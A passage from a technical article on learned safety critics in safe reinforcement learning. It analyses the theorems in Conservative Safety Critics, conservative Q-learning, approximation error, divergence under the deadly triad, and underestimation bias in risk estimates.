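| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| χ | Highest acceptable failure probability | 0.03 |
| ζ | Error in the measured failure rate | About 0.14 after 100 episodes, by Hoeffding's inequality |
| Δ/(1 − γ) | Credit for the critic's overestimate | 100 × Δ |
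| √(2δ)γε_C/(1 − γ)² | Allowance for the policy change | About 1,400 × ε_C |

The sampling error alone is more than four times the limit χ. Reducing it to 0.03 by the same inequality would take about 2,050 episodes with a single policy. (Theorem 1 states that ζ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. The proof of a later theorem in the same paper uses 1/√N, the rate in Hoeffding's inequality.)

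The allowance for the policy change is far larger. Nobody can calculate ε_C before the update, because it depends on the new policy, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use their cap on Q_C to conclude that ε_C is at most 2. The allowance can therefore reach 2,800. For the whole bound to fall below χ, they require

Δ > 2√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − γ)ζ

They leave this condition in symbols. With their settings, the right-hand side is 28 plus a negligible amount for sampling error.

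No critic in this system can overestimate by 28. If all risks lie between 0 and 1, every advantage lies between −1 and 1, so Δ can't exceed 2. Even an overestimate of 2, which itself looks impossible, would reduce the bound on the failure probability by only 200, to about 2,600, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. The proof uses the cap on Q_C to limit ε_C, but it also requires an overestimate that this cap rules out.

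The filter limits Δ even further. The proof assumes that the estimated advantage is at most 0.0003. No action has a risk below zero, so the true advantage is at least minus the old policy's risk in that state. Δ is therefore at most the old policy's average risk plus 0.0003. If that average is 5%, the credit for overestimation is at most about 5, compared with an allowance of 1,400 × ε_C.

### Whether the true values could rescue it

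The true ε_C may be far below 2. Risks lie between 0 and 1, so a policy change can't alter the average risk in any state by more than 1, which is half the paper's figure. If the KL limit held in every state instead of on average, ε_C would be at most about 0.071. The allowance would then be 99, and the required Δ would be 0.99. That is within the cap, but such a critic would give almost perfectly safe behaviour a failure probability close to 1.

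In the corridor, the allowance is much larger than the real change in failure probability. Suppose an update raises the chance of stepping towards the cliff from 0.20 to 0.25 in every position. The KL divergence is 0.007, which is within the limit. The failure probability from position 1 rises by about 0.08, from 0.247 to 0.325. The average risk of the next action in that position, by the old policy's values, rises by about 0.047. This increase is ε_C, and it gives an allowance of about 65.

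For this system, the identity at the start of the proof gives a better bound without any KL limit. An average can't exceed the largest value, so V(new) is at most V(old) + ε_C/(1 − γ), or V(old) + 100 × ε_C. The theorem's allowance is 14 times as large as this increase. It is smaller only when δ is below about 0.00005, 1/200 of the value in the experiments. Bringing the required Δ from 28 down to 2 requires the same reduction in δ. In the corridor, even the simpler bound allows V to increase by 4.7.

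Reducing δ by a factor of 200 would make learning very slow. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that provably keeps every policy within its constraints, but they replaced it with the looser KL limit because the guaranteed steps would be too small in practice. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) replaces its theoretical penalties with a KL limit for the same reason. The bound in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also contains the squared factor. The paper notes that this bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless δ shrinks too, and that it omits errors in the estimated advantages.

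Lowering γ would reduce the allowance more quickly, to about 12.7 × ε_C at γ = 0.9. But a failure 50 steps ahead would then count only about 0.5% as much as an immediate one, so the critic would miss most of the delayed danger it is supposed to predict.

### What conservative training guarantees

The claim that Δ is positive comes from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded data. Ordinary training then tends to overestimate the reward from actions that are rare in the data, because the agent can't try them and correct the estimate. Kumar and colleagues add a term that lowers estimated rewards. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the term's sign to raise estimated risk.

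For a table, the effect of the reversed term is easy to write out. At each update, the new entry for an action is

usual target + α × (π/π_D − 1)

where π is the current policy's probability of choosing the action in that state, and π_D is the action's share in the recorded data. The adjustment is positive for actions that the current policy chooses more often than the data do, and *negative* for actions that it chooses less often. Averaged over the policy's own choices, it is never negative. It is exactly zero when the policy and the data match.

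Kumar and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the policy's average value in each state, not on the value of each action. Their version of the training rule without the negative adjustments does bound the value of each action, but it is more pessimistic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues build on the version with the averaged bound, although their filter compares individual actions.

The difference can matter. Suppose the corridor data come from the original agent, which steps towards the cliff 20% of the time, and the current policy has reduced this to 5%. With γ = 1, α = 1, unlimited data and a table without caps, training converges to the following values at position 1.

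| | True risk | Conservative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Step towards the cliff | 1 | 0.25 |
| Step towards the exit | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| Average under the current policy | 0.053 | 0.49 |

The average is a large overestimate, as the theorem guarantees, but the fatal step has the lower predicted risk. An agent that drew 100 actions from this policy and chose the one with the lowest predicted risk would almost certainly walk off the cliff. The two predicted risks swap order at an α of about 0.8. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used 0.5 and also tried 5. A neural critic won't reproduce these values exactly, because training also shifts its predictions for neighbouring states and actions, but a guarantee about averages doesn't rule out this kind of error.

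Kumar and colleagues' guarantees become weaker as the critic moves away from a table:

- In the **tabular** case, α must be large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The main analysis assumes that the data contain every action in every recorded state, and the result covers only recorded states.
- With **linear function approximation**, α must also outweigh the approximation error.
- For **neural networks**, the proof uses the neural tangent kernel. This is a theory of very wide networks whose weights change so little during training that they behave almost like linear functions of fixed features.

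The neural case thus again relies on fixed features, which an ordinary deep critic lacks. Kumar and colleagues say it covers a subset of non-linear functions and leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

Their measurements are more encouraging than the theory. On three datasets for a simulated one-legged robot, they compared the average predicted value with the policy's actual return. The conservative estimates were too low by 43, 11 and 7, as intended. The version that bounds every entry was too low by 151, 23 and 157, and all the alternatives they tested overestimated. Conservative training can bias a deep network's estimates in the intended direction on average. However, the experiments used fixed datasets, whereas a safety critic learns while its policy and data keep changing.

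### Where the tables enter

Theorem 1 depends on visit counts through the choice of α. To reach the required Δ, Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapt Kumar and colleagues' tabular condition. Their minimum α contains one over the square root of the amount of data and a constant that depends on how noisy the costs and transitions are. Visit counts stay near zero for a robot with continuous joint angles, as they do for camera images.

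The condition cannot be met even with unlimited data, which removes the sampling terms. It then requires α to exceed 28 divided by the mismatch between successive policies. This mismatch is the average of π_new/π_old − 1 over the newer policy's actions. For small policy changes, it is about twice the KL divergence, so δ = 0.01 limits it to roughly 0.02. The minimum α is then about 1,400, which is 2,800 times the value used in the experiments. A larger α wouldn't help, because Q_C is capped.

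Under this condition, two parts of the design also conflict. The KL limit keeps successive policies similar, which reduces the allowance for the policy change, but the conservative term depends on the policies being different. If δ were 200 times smaller, the required Δ would fall by a factor of 14 and the mismatch by a factor of 200, so the minimum α would rise to about 20,000.

Theorem 3 in the same paper depends on tables openly. It states that if the limit χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t over the course of training, the total number of failures after T steps grows no faster than

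√(|S||A|T)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For continuous states or actions, the expression is infinite. Even for a table, it takes a long time to become informative. With 500-step episodes and a hidden constant of 1, the expression stays above the total number of episodes until the agent has taken 250,000 steps for every entry in the table. A table with ten entries would need 2.5 million steps.

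The proof of Theorem 3 also needs a large Δ. It sums the bound from Theorem 1 over all episodes and drops the last two terms, which is valid only if the credit for overestimation is at least as large as the allowance for the policy change. At the reported settings, Δ must be at least 14 × ε_C. Otherwise, each episode can add a fixed amount to the bound, which then grows in proportion to the number of episodes rather than its square root.

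Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove, in Theorem 2, that the safety constraint slows learning only slightly. The additional loss of reward after T updates is at most K/(ηT) times the sum of the Lagrange multipliers, where η is the learning rate. With their settings, the limit on K is about 5,600. They argue that the sum is bounded because the multiplier always decreases. But a multiplier that falls from 1 towards 0.5 still averages at least 0.5 however long training lasts, so the bound on the additional loss never shrinks to zero.

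### What happened in the experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments:

- a point agent that crosses a plane with traps
- a car that does the same with more complex dynamics
- a robot arm that pushes an upright block without toppling it
- the same arm pushing a block without leaving a marked area
- a four-legged robot that walks without falling

"Conservative Safety Critics" used four random seeds for training in each task. In the walking task, every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

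"Conservative Safety Critics" compares its method with several others, including a standard algorithm without safety constraints, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and Achiam and colleagues' algorithm. The most similar method also had a safety critic, but based its caution on the disagreement among 20 networks. The conservative critic reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, while earning similar or higher rewards. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm and the 20-network critic also reached failure rates near zero eventually, but took longer.

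"Conservative Safety Critics" also tests different values of the failure limit χ. Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning, as the theorems suggest. Even with χ = 0, there were "quite a few failures" early in training. The average failure rate in these tests fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, though this can't apply to χ = 0 because a failure rate can't be negative. Theorem 1 is meant to hold at every update, including those in the first 500 episodes.

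Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 100 draws breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. They say they need the limit because without it, the agent would stop acting whenever the critic overestimated danger so much that no action passed. They maintain that the guarantee holds for most of training because the measured failure rate stays below χ. That is a good result for the system but little evidence for the theorem. Any failure rate would satisfy a bound of 2,600, so no outcome of these experiments could have contradicted the theorem.

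### Did the theory improve the design?

A theorem can be useful for design even if its numbers are not. Bharadhwaj and colleagues present their experiments as agreeing with their theoretical guidance, and the bound does suggest each part of the system: a critic that overestimates danger, small updates, and a filter that becomes stricter after a bad round. The system had fewer failures than the alternatives, so the theory may have led the researchers to a good design for broadly the right reasons.

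The evidence for this is mixed. The comparison with the 20-network critic is the most informative, because both systems check actions with a learned critic and differ mainly in how they make it cautious. The conservative critic did better, which supports the basic idea. In the other comparisons, the systems differ in several ways at once. For example, Achiam and colleagues' algorithm has no action filter, which could explain its higher failure rate, rather than the lack of a conservative critic.

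The tests of α are evidence against a close link between the theory and the method's performance. In the tabular formula, the overestimate is proportional to α, so increasing α from 0.05 to 5 should make the critic 100 times more pessimistic until it reaches its cap. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report nearly the same performance at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. Perhaps a little conservatism is enough, or perhaps most of the benefit comes from choosing the least risky of up to 100 actions. A run with α = 0 and everything else unchanged would help distinguish these explanations, but the lowest value in the reported tests of α is 0.05.

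The response to χ is weaker evidence than it appears, because any method that penalises predicted risk more heavily under a stricter limit should fail less often and learn more slowly, whether or not its critic is conservative. In another test, the researchers gave the car's critic 1,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe before training, and failures fell substantially. This suggests much of the early danger arises because the critic has seen too few failures, a problem that neither α nor δ addresses.

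Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the failures at χ = 0 mainly to the network's early approximation error, "which we cannot account for precisely in the theoretical results". Theorem 1 has no separate term for this error and assumes Δ is positive. If the network underestimates the average advantage by just 0.01, Δ is −0.01 and the bound rises by 1, which makes it vacuous even if the policy didn't change.

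## Approximation error and unstable training

A neural critic can be wrong because it cannot represent the true risks, or because training never settles on the best values it could represent. More data of the same kind fixes neither problem.

### A straight line through the corridor

In the corridor, the failure probabilities at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 21/85, 5/85 and 1/85. Suppose a designer knows them exactly but gives the critic only two features, the constant 1 and the position *s*. The critic's values must then lie on a straight line. The least-squares line has the values 19/85, 9/85 and −1/85, or about 0.224, 0.106 and −0.012.

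The negative probability at position 3 does no harm, since the agent is almost safe there. The other two errors cause a filter to make opposite mistakes. With a threshold of 0.23, the filter lets the agent step back from position 2 to position 1, where the true risk is 0.247. With a threshold of 0.1, it blocks every step to position 2, although the true risk there is only 0.059. An agent at position 1 then has no permitted step, because its only other step is to the cliff.

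No other straight line does much better, because each is off by at least 3/85, or about 0.035, in at least one of the three positions. A designer can avoid underestimating the danger by drawing the line through the true values at positions 1 and 3, but the estimated risk at position 2 is then 0.129, more than twice the true value.

The feature (1/4)^s would remove the error, but the designer would have to know to include it. A neural network can learn useful features itself, so its approximation error may well be tiny. For a robot, though, nobody knows the exact risks needed to measure that error.

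### How small errors add up

Bootstrapping can turn a tiny approximation error into a large one. An exact Bellman update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, but a network adds an approximation error each time. If that error is never larger than ε, then

new error ≤ γ × old error + ε

Each further update multiplies the earlier contributions by γ and adds another ε. The initial error fades away, and the rest adds up to at most

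ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per update can therefore grow to 0.1, which is as large as the threshold in many of the examples so far. The derivation requires only the contraction property, which *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) proves for safety values in finite tables.

The total gets close to this limit only if the errors have the same sign. A state from which failure is certain after 200 steps has an exact discounted risk of 0.99^200, or 0.134, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would block the action that leads there. If the network's value is 0.001 too low at every update, the error builds up to 0.087 along the path. The estimate is then 0.047, so the filter allows the action. Errors of mixed sign would partly cancel, but similar states share a network's weights, so their errors often have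 the same sign.

The problem is much smaller over short horizons. At γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.01 instead of 0.1. In the corridor with γ = 1, the formula gives infinity, but an agent starting at position 1 takes only about 3.4 steps on average before the episode ends, so the error is at most about 3.4ε. In episodes of 500 steps with γ = 0.99, the error can reach nearly 100ε.

### Why a low average error is not enough

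In this derivation, ε limits the error for every state and action. Training minimises the average error, which is a much weaker requirement. A critic with a mean squared error as low as 0.0001 over 10,000 recorded actions could be exact for 9,999 of them and assign a risk of 0 to the remaining action, which is certain to fail.

Averages also give more weight to the states that the agent visits most. If the unfiltered corridor agent starts every episode at position 2, only a tenth of its visits are to position 1. Fitting the line to these visits, instead of weighting each position equally, changes the estimates as follows.

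| Position | Share of visits | True risk | Line with equal weights | Line weighted by visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.247 | 0.224 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.059 | 0.106 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.012 | −0.012 | −0.005 |

Over the agent's visits, the root mean squared error falls from 0.037 with the first line to 0.031 with the second, but the underestimate at position 1 almost triples, from 0.024 to 0.069. As a result, a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would block steps to position 1 under the first line and allow them under the second. A working filter makes this problem worse because it keeps the agent away from dangerous states, which reduces their share of the data.

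### Tightening the threshold

If the designer knows the largest possible error, there is a simple remedy. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) states it for a critic that predicts how badly the agent will violate a constraint. A function *h* measures the violation at each moment and is positive when the agent is unsafe. The critic Q_h(s,a) estimates the highest value *h* will reach after the action if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. An action is acceptable if the true value is at most 0.

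Suppose the estimate is within ε_Q of the true value for every state and action that the filter evaluates. The true value is then at most the estimate plus ε_Q. If the filter accepts only actions with an estimate of −ε_Q or less, every accepted action has a true value of 0 or less and is therefore acceptable. If the threshold stays at 0, the filter can accept a dangerous action, but only one whose true value is between 0 and ε_Q.

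For a critic that predicts a probability, the equivalent remedy is to subtract ε_Q from the threshold. The largest error of the first corridor line is 4/85, or about 0.047. Lowering the threshold from 0.23 to 0.183 blocks position 1 and still allows position 2, so the remedy works well in this case.

Subtracting ε_Q from the threshold works less well when errors have built up through bootstrapping. If the only known limit on ε_Q is the 0.1 derived above, a threshold of 0.1 becomes 0, and the filter blocks every action with any predicted risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' threshold is 0.0003 after a round without failures, so it stays above zero only if ε_Q is below 0.0003. At γ = 0.99, that would require an error below 0.000003 per update.

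The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe ε_Q. Measuring it would require the true value for every state and action the filter might evaluate, including actions the agent has never taken, and a designer who had those values wouldn't need a critic.

Training does provide a related quantity, the Bellman residual, which is the difference between the critic's value and its own target. If the residual were at most ρ for every state and action, the critic's error would be at most ρ/(1 − γ). But the training data contain only the actions the agent took, and training reduces the average squared residual rather than the largest one.

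Testing the agent gives indirect evidence. Li and colleagues use the critic to label each starting state safe or unsafe, run the policy from there, and count how often a state labelled safe led to a violation. This false-safe rate is useful, but it is another average, and it combines errors in the critic with errors in the policy. A state can be safe under the best possible policy even if the trained policy commits a violation when started there.

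Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to know when a bound on ε_Q holds. They kept the threshold at 0 in their experiments, so their good results are evidence for the method without the margin. On two simulated tasks with a speed limit, their agents exceeded the limit for an average of 0.5 and 0.0 steps per episode, while two of the other methods trained against a budget of 25.

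### Estimates without a certificate

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a similar critic in *FAITH*, a safety filter for humanoid robots. They call the filter's acceptance condition a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate because of approximation error and discounting.

The effect of discounting can be seen in the critic's training target:

(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), Q_h(s′,a′)}

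Without discounting, the target would be the maximum, which is the worst violation from now on. The discounted target also gives some weight to the present value of *h*. The present value is never higher than the maximum, so discounting can only lower the estimate and make the situation look safer than it is.

Suppose that *h* is −1 now and will jump to 0.1 after some number of steps, whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.99, a critic that solves its equation exactly gives a value just above 0 nine steps before the violation and just below 0 ten steps before. It therefore labels a state as safe when an unavoidable violation is ten or more steps away. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the warning to 95 steps, but it also raises the upper bound on accumulated error from 100ε to 1,000ε. Reducing the bias from discounting therefore weakens the guarantee against approximation error.

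Zhang and colleagues also tested the filter on a problem simple enough to have a known solution, in which a point accelerates along a line and must stay within limits. This is one of the few cases in which researchers can compare a learned safety critic with the exact solution. The learned boundary was close to the exact one in the states the agent visited, and the agent stayed safe from every starting state where that was possible.

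No such comparison exists for their simulated humanoid, which has 29 powered joints. When it walked near areas reserved for people, it stayed out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 runs with the filter and 80.37% without it. When it was also pushed at the start, it stayed out in 85.45% of runs with the filter and 21.53% without it. About 600 of the runs with both the push and the filter therefore had violations. Some of these were probably unavoidable, but without the exact safe set nobody can tell how many were due to the critic.

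Yang and colleagues' feasible policy iteration shows a similar difference between small and large problems. For finite tables, they prove that the set of states from which the policy is safe never shrinks during training and that the policy approaches the best safe one. For continuous problems, they replace the tables with networks. Their critic predicts γ^N, where *N* is the number of steps until the first violation, so a state that never leads to a violation has a value of 0.

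They use γ = 0.99 and treat predicted values below 0.1 as safe, which allows states from which a violation is certain but at least 230 steps away. Yang and colleagues point out that such a threshold is valid if an agent that can avoid violations for some finite number of steps can avoid them forever. Approximation error shortens this distance. If every update underestimated the value by 0.001, the critic would also accept states only 170 steps from a certain violation.

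On four control tasks, including lane keeping and a simulated quadrotor, the network version had no violations in any test episode, while all four comparison methods violated the constraints on at least one task. The test episodes started from a grid of states, probably only about 15 to 24 per task judging by the reported percentages, so they could easily have missed a small unsafe region between grid points. Yang and colleagues describe violations during training as near zero on four robot navigation tasks with many more state variables. The method works well with neural networks, but the theorem's guarantee of strict safety no longer applies.

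Methods that constrain the policy update directly have a similar gap. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) proves that its idealised update converges to zero cost in finite problems if a zero-cost policy exists. For the version that works with networks, it proves only that a small enough step in the chosen direction reduces the expected cost, as long as the cost gradient isn't zero.

### Why training may never settle

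Even when the critic can represent the true risks exactly, training may move its estimates away from them. This can happen when a method combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from data gathered by another). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the deadly triad. The safety critics of Li et al., Zhang et al. and Yang et al. combine all three, because they are neural networks that bootstrap and learn from stored experience.

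*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) shows the problem with a two-state example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy, in which the first state always leads to the second. The critic has one weight *w* and one feature, which is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so its estimates are *w* and 2*w*. If no failure ever happens, the correct estimates are both 0, and the critic can represent them with *w* = 0.

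If training updates only the first state, its target is γ × 2w and its present estimate is *w*. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each update changes the weight by

0.1 × (1.98w − w) = 0.098w

Each update multiplies the weight by 1.098, so it grows about 11,500-fold in 100 updates. Raising the estimate for the first state also raises the estimate for the second, which raises the target again. A table avoids this feedback because each state has its own entry.

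The outcome depends on how often training updates each state. Suppose the agent stays in the second state with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise ends the episode safely. An update of the second state then reduces the weight by about 4.4% on average.

| Data used for training | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|
| First state only | Grows by 9.8% per update |
| Both states equally often | Grows by about 5% per pair of updates |
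| As often as the agent visits them (1 to 10) | Shrinks by about 30% per episode |

When each state appears in the data as often as the agent visits it, the second state gets enough updates to correct the errors that the first state's updates introduce. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that bootstrapping with a linear function converges in this on-policy case, where the data come from the policy being evaluated.

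However, convergence does not imply accuracy. When the straight-line critic for the corridor learns by bootstrapping from the random agent's episodes, it converges to a risk estimate of 0.134 for position 1. The true risk is 0.247, and the best-fitting line for the same visits gives 0.178. At a threshold of 0.15, the critic would let the agent step back to the edge of the cliff, even though the theorem fully applies to it.

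A deep critic usually meets neither condition of the theorem, because its data come from many earlier policies and its output is not linear in its weights. On-policy data alone would not restore the guarantee, since *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example in which on-policy training also diverges.

Other update rules converge with off-policy data. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) calls gradient and emphatic temporal-difference learning the two most important solutions for evaluating a fixed policy. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues observed that researchers had mostly not extended such methods to non-linear functions and rarely used them in practice.

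### How often deep networks diverge

The two-state example shows that divergence is possible, but not how common it is. To find out, van Hasselt and colleagues trained networks on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, repeating each run three times. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They called any larger estimate soft divergence.

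The estimates never grew without limit, but soft divergence occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning, an off-policy method for learning the value of actions. Estimates often rose above a million and later returned to a plausible range. Runs with unrealistic estimates tended to play worse.

Each part of the triad mattered, though not always in the expected way:

- **Bootstrapping.** With ordinary Q-learning, 94% of runs soft-diverged when the target used an estimate after one step, and 21% when it used ten observed steps first.
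- **Off-policy data.** Replaying surprising transitions more often, which moves the data further from the agent's own experience, raised the rate from 52% to 77%.
- **Function approximation.** The researchers expected larger networks to behave more like tables and be more stable. Instead, the rate rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger ones.

Using ten observed steps also lowers the limit on accumulated approximation error to ε/(1 − γ^10), which is about 0.01 instead of 0.1 when ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. However, the observed steps come from whichever policy collected the data, so without a correction they describe that policy's risk rather than the current policy's.

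These results are old, and they concern rewards in games. They also understate how much errors in value estimates matter for safety. Some runs played well with estimates of around 1,000, apparently because the actions were still in roughly the right order. An agent that picks the action with the highest value needs only that order, but a safety filter compares each value with a fixed threshold, so it can fail even when the critic ranks every action correctly.

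### Target networks and normalisation

The usual protection against instability is a target network, an older copy of the critic that supplies the training targets. It slows the feedback, because a change to the critic doesn't immediately change its targets. In the Atari experiments, methods with a target network were the most stable. Li et al. and Zhang et al. still use one in their safety critics.

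A target network delays divergence in the two-state example but does not prevent it. While the target network's weight is fixed, training on the first state moves the critic's weight towards 1.98 times that value. The target network then copies the critic's new weight and the process repeats, so the weight can nearly double with each copy.

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, prove that a different design, which combines LayerNorm with ℓ2 regularisation, can converge without a target network, even with off-policy data. LayerNorm rescales the outputs of a hidden layer to a standard size for each input, and ℓ2 regularisation is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero.

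In the two-state example, the weight grows because the next state's feature is twice as large as the feature of the state being updated. LayerNorm limits the size of the next state's features. If the updated state has a feature of size *z* and the next state's feature is at most 1, the growth rate is at most γz − z², which is never more than γ²/4, or about 0.245 at γ = 0.99, whichever policy collected the data. A penalty slightly stronger than that cancels the growth. The network's non-linearity is a separate source of instability that shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider.

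The theorem has conditions that matter for safety critics. The network must be wide enough, but Gallici and colleagues don't say how wide. Its activation functions must be smooth, which rules out the common ReLU function that Yang and colleagues use. The training data must also come from a fixed distribution, but an agent's data distribution keeps changing as it learns.

Gallici and colleagues warn that the penalty pulls the solution towards zero when it is strong, and they recommend using it sparingly. This effect is worse for safety than for reward, because zero means no danger for a safety critic with a linear output. In a table where each update applies a penalty of 0.245 to the updated entry, the entry for a state ten steps before a certain failure would settle at about 0.08, while the correct discounted risk is 0.90. Training would be stable, but a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would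 let the agent continue.

In practice, the penalty may be unnecessary. Gallici and colleagues tested LayerNorm combined with the penalty on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make off-policy learning diverge even with linear functions. Training was stable, mostly because of LayerNorm, and needed only a small penalty. LayerNorm alone was enough in all their other environments. This is good evidence that normalisation makes training more stable, but the tests measured game scores and did not check whether the learned values were accurate.

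### Instability between 0 and 1

Designers can keep a critic that estimates failure probability from outputting values as large as a million by limiting its range. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap theirs at 1. Yang and colleagues use a sigmoid function, which keeps every output between 0 and 1, and report that this makes convergence easier by ruling out very large bootstrapping errors.

Limiting a critic's output hides the most obvious sign of instability but may not remove the cause. Suppose the estimates in the two-state example are clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and training again updates only the first state. If the weight starts at 0.01, the estimates rise until they settle at 0.99 for the first state and 1 for the second. If it starts at −0.01, both estimates are 0. The starting weight can therefore determine whether the critic blocks everything or allows everything, while the true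 risk has no influence because the data contain no outcomes from the second state.

In a larger network, instability could also make predictions swing between high and low values during training, or differ widely between runs with different random seeds. Engineers can check for instability by recording the critic's output before clipping. Values far outside the range from 0 to 1 correspond to soft divergence in the Atari experiments. This check doesn't work with a sigmoid, which keeps every output within that range, but engineers can still track predictions for a fixed set of states and compare them with how often the agent fails from those states.

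The training loss is a poor measure of a safety critic's accuracy. If one recorded transition in 1,000 is a failure, a critic that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.001, because its bootstrapped targets are also 0 for all the other transitions.

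## Why learned safety critics underestimate danger

Approximation error and unstable training can make a critic's risk estimates too high or too low. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk tends to favor underestimates, because the action that looks safest is often one whose risk the critic has underestimated.

### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose an agent can choose between five actions, each with a true risk of 0.10. The critic's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03, so each estimate is right on average. But the lowest of five such errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations below zero. The lowest estimate therefore averages

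0.10 − 1.16 × 0.03 ≈ 0.065

A filter with a threshold of 0.08 should block all five actions. But the action with the lowest estimate passes about 77% of the time, compared with 25% for an action picked without looking at the estimates.

Whenever the errors have a mean of zero, the lowest estimate is, on average, no higher than the lowest true risk. With rewards, the highest estimate tends to be too high instead. An agent that picks the highest of five estimated rewards expects about 0.135 when each true reward is 0.10. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace the argument to a 1993 paper by Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz. They also draw on TD3, a 2018 algorithm that trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their estimates. The equivalent for a safety critic is to use the higher of two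 estimates.

The size of the bias depends on how much the actions' risks differ, how much error their estimates share, and how many estimates are compared. If four of the five actions had a risk of 0.30, the lowest estimate would almost always belong to the fifth, and the bias would nearly vanish. It would also vanish if all five estimates had the same error, and similar actions share much of their error in a neural network. With 100 independent errors, the lowest estimate would average only 0.025. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agent picks the least risky of up to 100 draws, so it is exposed to this bias, although its conservative training penalty raises the average estimate.

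### Where the selection happens

Some critics train on a target that contains the lowest estimated cost over actions at the next state, min Q_C(s′,a′), so every update selects errors that make actions look safer than they are.

Most of the safety critics discussed so far evaluate a policy instead, so their target uses the actions that the policy would take rather than a minimum over actions. The bias arises when training adjusts the policy to lower the critic's output. Thananjeyan and colleagues' recovery policy is trained directly to lower this output, and a policy with a Lagrangian penalty is trained to lower it whenever the multiplier is above zero.

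Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3 to this case. It compares two policies after one small update: the policy that the critic's estimates produce, and the policy that the true values would have produced. The argument links them as follows:

estimated risk of the critic's policy ≤ estimated risk of the true-value policy ≤ true risk of the true-value policy ≤ true risk of the critic's policy

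The outer two inequalities hold because each policy is at least as good as the other under the values that produced it. The middle inequality is an assumption. Zero-mean errors satisfy it on average, since the true-value policy doesn't depend on them. If a critic overestimates danger by enough, the assumption fails and the conclusion no longer follows.

Filtering actions by their estimated risk also favors underestimates, even if the policy ignores the critic. If the policy keeps proposing actions with a true risk of 0.10, about a quarter of them get estimates below the example's threshold of 0.08 and pass the filter. Those estimates average 0.062. The critic can therefore be unbiased over all proposed actions and still underestimate the risk of the ones the agent takes.

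### How the error spreads backwards

Bootstrapping passes the bias to earlier states. For example, a chain of states with γ = 1 might offer five actions in each state. Before the last state, every action leads safely to the next state. In the last state, every action has a true risk of 0.10, so the true risk is 0.10 throughout the chain. The critic's target is the lowest estimate at the next state, and fitting adds new independent errors in every state.

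| State | True risk | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| One step earlier | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Two steps earlier | 0.10 | −0.005 |

Two steps before the dangerous choice, the critic's estimate no longer shows any danger. Minimisation tends to give the errors the same sign, so they add up instead of partly cancelling.

Experience can correct the error, because the agent takes the actions that look safe and observes the results, but the correction requires failures. If the true risk of such an action is 0.10, the first failure comes on the tenth attempt on average. A critic that learns from a fixed dataset doesn't get this correction, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that the bias can then accumulate.

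### Bias in existing methods

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured the cost critic's bias in SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy algorithm with a Lagrangian penalty. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy often exceeded its cost limit.

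A small error can cause this, because the multiplier depends on whether the estimated cost is above or below the limit. With a limit of 10, a true cost of 10.5 and an estimate of 9.5, training reduces the penalty when it should increase it.

Gao and colleagues found the same underestimation in two on-policy methods, PID-Lagrangian and Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation (CPO). PID-Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier according to the current violation, its accumulated total and its recent change. The researchers averaged the discounted cost over 1,000 episodes to obtain the true value. Their graphs show that the underestimation was consistent and significant in several environments during training.

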